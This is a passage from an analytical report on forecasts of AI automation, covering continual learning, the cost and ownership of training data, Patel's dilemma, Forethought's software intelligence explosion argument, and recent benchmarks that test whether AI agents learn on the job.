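Bricken's forecast fits the table's second row because he assumed developers could easily get the data for every task, even if they had to teach each one separately. He and Douglas both expected to do better than this. Douglas thinks transfer will broaden as developers train on more kinds of task, as in the third row. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 article in the online AI magazine Transformer, quotes Douglas's prediction that continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way" during 2026. If he was right, the last two rows would soon apply.

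DePue also belongs in the second row, since he considers fundamental progress in algorithms too slow and unpredictable to plan around. He adds that no amount of efficiency can replace information that nobody has recorded, so he expects data to stay valuable even if algorithms improve. He gives no date for an automated economy.

Mechanize's founders expected automation to take much longer. Besiroglu told Patel to take five years, or 20 per cent, off Erdil's estimate, which gives about 2040 or 2041. Erdil thought people underestimate what jobs involve. A travel agent, for example, books flights but spends most of her time on other things. He also thought an AI that can do each step might not be able to combine them.

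Besiroglu's other reason was a rough count of the major abilities AI had gained, such as fluent language or abstract reasoning. Over the previous decade, it had gained about one every three years, while the computing used in the largest training runs grew about a thousandfold each time. He thought that computing could grow only another thousandfold to ten-thousandfold before it took up a sizeable share of the world's output. At the old rate, that would be enough for one more major ability. He suggested that models might still need three: staying coherent over long projects, acting independently, and fully understanding images and sound. These would take nine years even if progress didn't slow. This kind of forecast depends heavily on how one counts abilities. Besiroglu said he would change his mind if a model could finish an unfamiliar new computer game for which it had little training data.

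Mechanize's founders can have such long timelines and still build training data for a living, because the company is starting with software engineering and treats the automation of all valuable work as a long-term goal. If developers need new environments for the next 20 years, the founders will have customers for that long. Douglas and Patel have both invested in the company, so they would also benefit.

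Dwarkesh Patel wrote in December 2025 that he expected general AI within "the next decade or two" and human-level continual learning in perhaps another 5 to 10 years. He thought AI companies would earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2030 without having automated all office work. He accepts that developers can teach models common office tasks with present methods, so his view of the near future is closer to DePue's than it appears from their arguments. They disagree mostly about how much work would remain.

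Patel gives a further reason for doubt in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026). A task has to be "grindable" as well as easy to check, meaning that many copies of a model can attempt it from the same starting point. A thousand copies can each try to repair the same faulty program, but a 1948 Senate campaign can't be rerun with one decision changed. He thinks this helps explain why models have been slow to learn to use websites. It is easy to check whether an order went through, but a shopping site's owner will block a thousand automated shoppers, so developers would have to make their own copy of the site.

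In Forethought's forecast, the assumption about data changes partway through. Developers first use present methods to automate AI research, then use that automated research to find a way of learning that needs far less data. Forethought guesses that AI would then learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year.

### Patel's dilemma

AI companies pay for environments that teach models to use web browsers and build financial models in Excel. Patel argues that this makes little sense if general AI is close, because models would then soon learn on the job as people do, and teaching them these programs in advance would be pointless.

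Whether general AI is close depends on what the term means. Patel suggests defining it as a system that can completely automate 95 per cent of office jobs. Bricken and DePue could agree that such a system is far off and still be right about most office tasks, because neither claims that a model trained on data collected for each task would be general. To argue against them, Patel needs his separate claim that no predefined set of skills is enough for even one job.

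Teaching a model in advance is not pointless if enough customers share the cost. Suppose a model needs ten hours of an employee's time, at $50 an hour, to learn a payroll program on the job, so each firm spends $500. Teaching the program in advance costs $3.4 million in the middle case of the earlier estimate, which is cheaper overall if more than 6,800 firms use the program. If only one firm uses it, learning on the job is far cheaper. Patel already accepts the cost-sharing argument for common tools.

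If copies of a model can share what they learn, one firm could teach every copy the payroll program for $500, and nobody would need to pay $3.4 million. But the firm would have to agree to let the lessons leave its systems.

AI developers don't know when models will be able to learn on the job. A developer that sees a 50 per cent chance of this happening within two years should still buy data that pays for itself in six months. Buying data therefore doesn't show that a developer expects its models to remain poor learners.

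Patel's 2026 essay on learning on the job describes a possibility his dilemma left out. Models might become so good at learning within a session that they never need to change their weights. The *context window* is the amount of text a model can consider at once. If it held everything an employee reads and hears in her first six months, the model could consult all of it before every decision. Six months of full-time work is about 1,040 hours, and at 2,000 words an hour that comes to

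1,040 × 2,000 ≈ 2.1 million words.

According to Transformer, several companies' models already had context windows of one to two million tokens in January 2026, so the words alone would nearly fit in one. Video of her screen would take up far more space.

A model may use text poorly even when it fits in the context window. Patel cites Amodei's remark that models trained on short contexts may get worse when users give them long ones. Patel takes this as a hint that practice on short tasks doesn't automatically prepare a model for long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into it. He also thinks a record that grows with every day of work would become impractical, so the lessons eventually have to go into the weights.

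### Automating AI research first

Another reply to the dilemma is that training in advance only has to produce an automated AI researcher. Millions of copies of it could then work out how models should learn on the job.

Patel doubted this for two reasons. He found it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have worked on for most of a century. He also pointed out that automating AI research doesn't require teaching a model to make a consultant's slides, so the companies' purchases suggest they have a different plan.

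The argument about slides is weak, because a company can fund research by selling a model that makes good slides. The argument about the missing ability is more serious. Forethought agrees that AI will probably still learn less efficiently than people when it first matches them at research, but thinks AI can make up for this with speed, knowledge and the number of copies working at once. People have also built machines that can do things people can't, such as play chess at a superhuman level. By the time of his June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel was treating the matter as a question he still had to answer.

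Forethought calls the period after AI matches human researchers a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI software without needing many more chips. Its argument has four steps:

1. An AI company's systems become able to make about as much research progress on their own as its human researchers could without modern AI.
2. These systems compress many years of progress into about one year, working inside a data centre.
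3. They find a way for AI to learn real jobs from as little data as people need, or less.
4. Developers record people doing those jobs, or make agreements with individual firms, and the AI learns from the results.

Step 3 could happen in several ways. Researchers might find a more efficient training algorithm, though Forethought isn't sure this alone would reach human level. Models might get much better at learning within a session by keeping notes as internal states instead of words. They could also generate many practice examples from a little real data. Or the automated researchers could find a different approach.

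If step 1 happened at the end of 2028, the explosion would end around the end of 2029. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the explosion's length, and doubling it would move the end to around the end of 2030. If learning jobs took another year, competitive industries would automate most of their work by the end of 2030, or by the end of 2031 if the explosion took twice as long.

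The date therefore depends mostly on when step 1 happens. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, says in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that he has reluctantly come to believe that AI research will be automated end to end. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a less confident forecast. It puts the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at a little under 30 per cent, up from about 15 per cent, after models improved greatly on large software tasks that are easy to check.

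Step 2 is also uncertain. *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes experts' disagreement to a lack of strong evidence, because existing studies use flawed data and models. Better software may also depend on experiments that need more computing power, so the software intelligence explosion could stall even with plenty of data. Forethought accepts this but treats it as a separate problem.

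### Would the new algorithm work outside the data centre?

Forethought expects the new algorithm to work on real jobs because learning algorithms, such as AlphaZero, have often worked in new fields. Researchers developed the transformer for text, but it also works for images, sound and robots. Humans evolved their ability to learn when they were hunters, and they now use it to study string theory.

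These examples show that a learning algorithm can be useful in fields far from the one it was developed for, but Forethought chose examples that succeeded. Erdil said that people tried to apply AlphaZero's approach to mathematics and other fields, and that it didn't work very well. AlphaZero had a perfect simulator and a clear winner for every game, while few firms have a perfect simulator or an equally clear measure of success. Forethought limits its claim to algorithms that don't look highly specialised, but it may be hard to tell whether an algorithm is specialised until somebody tries it elsewhere.

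The transformer works for robots, but robots that use it still need far more practice than people do. Forethought's forecast requires the new algorithm to work in each new field and to remain efficient there. If researchers developed the algorithm on programming and mathematics, it might be efficient partly because it could retry the same problem many times, which isn't possible in work such as meeting clients.

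Forethought proposes that developers design a learning algorithm on some digital tasks, then test it on very different ones, such as the game *World of Warcraft*, specialised accounting software and awkward government computer systems. They would revise it until it learned all of them quickly, and also try it on a few real jobs. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, made a similar argument in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. He thinks an algorithm that lets AI quickly learn law, Pokémon and drug discovery would probably need only a small sample of physical tasks to confirm that it works on those too.

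Reed doubts that automated researchers could compare two such algorithms without a varied set of real problems. This is a good reason to include real jobs in the test, but it doesn't show that developers would need data on every job. They could have a model spend a month learning 20 unrelated occupations in parallel, then compare it with human beginners who had the same month. If it kept up in all 20, Forethought's claim would be fairly well supported for work whose results appear within a month. The test would provide little evidence about decisions such as where to build a factory, whose results take much longer to appear.

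Reed and DePue both argue that even an excellent algorithm needs data to learn from. Forethought proposes that we start recording people's work, which should work for most jobs people already do but not for decisions that take years to judge.

### Data for automating AI research

Forethought concedes that data could significantly delay step 1. There is plenty of public code, but much less data on research judgement, such as choosing which experiment to run next. If practice on one kind of research task doesn't help much with others, developers may have to record researchers' screens and build environments for most parts of the work. They would face the data-collection problem that the new algorithm was supposed to solve.

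Collecting data for AI research alone would be a much smaller problem, however. AI companies own the records of their own research, employ the experts, and can watch their models fail. In the middle case, an average occupation costs about $69 million to cover. If AI research cost a hundred times that, it would come to $6.9 billion, roughly what DePue thinks developers already spend on outside data each year.

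Money may not be enough to collect all the data. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments for leading AI developers, told Transformer that a shortage of expertise was a severe limit. One of his projects trains models to resist hidden malicious instructions, and few people are good enough at such attacks to write the exercises. Reed told the magazine that AI research also includes running huge computer clusters and making chips. He thought that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera, developers would need months of recordings, their first attempt at using them would fail, and the delays would add up to years.

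New research methods create another data shortage. Current models understand the transformer because people have written millions of articles and programs about it. If AI invented a replacement, no such collection would exist, and a model that needs many examples would understand its own invention poorly. Forethought calls this the *paradigm tax*. Developers could have AI generate the examples, which would take time and computing power, until models learned efficiently enough not to need them.

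This gives Patel's doubt some support. An automated researcher that learns slowly would be weakest on new ideas, which it needs to find a better way of learning. Forethought thinks this would slow progress but not stop it. According to Transformer, optimists and sceptics agree that general AI needs new discoveries. The optimists expect them within months once AI does the research, while the sceptics think they could take five years, 20 years or longer.

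### Leaving the records with their owner

If a model could learn on the job, a customs broker wouldn't have to sell its files. It could run the model on its own computers, give it access to records of old shipments, and let staff correct its mistakes. What the model learned would stay with the broker.

This would remove much of firms' reason to refuse. It would also reduce the privacy problem, although any customer details the model retains would still need protection, and the law would still limit how a firm can use them. The developer would need a model with enough general skill to be useful in its first week, so it would still collect data on common tasks such as bookkeeping, but it wouldn't need a complete list of tasks.

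AI companies would have a strong reason to want the lessons back. Patel estimates that 30 to 50 per cent of their computing goes to running models for users, and complains that the models learn almost nothing from this work. His December 2025 essay describes Beren Millidge's suggestion that specialised copies could work in many firms and send what they learn back to a central model. This would revive the broker's original fear, because its rivals could use the central model too. The broker might agree to share what the model learned about using a standard customs program, but not about how the broker's staff persuade inspectors.

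Keeping each copy's lessons separate would slow the developer down, since a thousand copies at a thousand firms might each need to be corrected for the same mistake. This would matter much less if each copy learned as efficiently as a human, because it would need only a few corrections.

### How well models learn on the job now

Most models in use have fixed weights. If a developer trains one on new material, it may suddenly lose much of what it learned earlier, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. Transformer describes the usual workarounds. A developer can mix old examples with the new ones, or store notes in a database that the model can search. The developer can also leave the main weights alone and train a small set of extra ones, a method called *low-rank adaptation*. The broker could keep these extra weights for itself. Low-rank adaptation works for small adjustments but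 works poorly for large new skills.

IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* describes a more ambitious design, Google's Nested Learning, in which some parts of a model change quickly and others slowly. Google reported better results than a standard transformer on several tests, but Gabe Goodhart, an IBM researcher, said these didn't resolve the problem of forgetting. He also warned that a model that keeps learning could behave differently for different users. A bank that approved such a model would have to keep checking that it still followed the rules.

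People at some new companies are more optimistic, though they are describing what they hope to build. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has co-founded Oak Lab to build systems that learn continuously from experience. He calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, Jessy Lin of the start-up Engram says her company wants to train the details of a particular job into a model's weights.

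Recent tests try to separate learning from what a model already knows. In *ContinualSkillBench* (2026), an AI agent works through 100 related subtasks in each of five fields. After each subtask, it gets feedback and can save or revise a written skill. Comparing its performance with that of an agent that does the subtasks independently shows how much the saved experience helps. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) uses environments whose rules weren't in the training data. For example, an agent may have to try several commands to find out which joints each one moves. This test comes close to providing the evidence Besiroglu wanted from an unfamiliar game.

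*Learning on the Job* (2026) uses a simulated bank, where a model has to deal with a customer and leave the bank's database in the correct state. The bank's policies aren't in the prompt. The best published models succeed on about 25 per cent of attempts, and on only about 40 per cent when they get the necessary documents at the start. So providing the rules solves only a small part of the problem, even at this bank, where somebody has already written them down.

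The test's main measure is stricter because it counts a task only if the model succeeds on every one of several attempts. A model with an 80 per cent chance of success on a task would get it right four times in a row only 41 per cent of the time. One of the two models in the study is Mistral Large, which a bank could run on its own computers if it won't send its records to a developer.

*Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) tests agents on work assignments that build on earlier ones. It found that continual learning remains a key challenge for current *agent harnesses*, the software that manages a model's tools and memory. This result makes Douglas's prediction for 2026 look too optimistic, at least for systems that outsiders can test. It fits better with Patel's expectation that a company would release something in 2026 that it called continual learning, but that human-level learning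 would still be years away.

These results are weaker evidence about methods that change the weights, since an agent that only writes notes can fail for reasons that don't apply to those methods. Patel doubts that written notes could ever let a model do whole jobs as well as people. If he is right, better harnesses won't solve the problem, and firms will have to wait for models that can update their weights on the job without forgetting what they already know.
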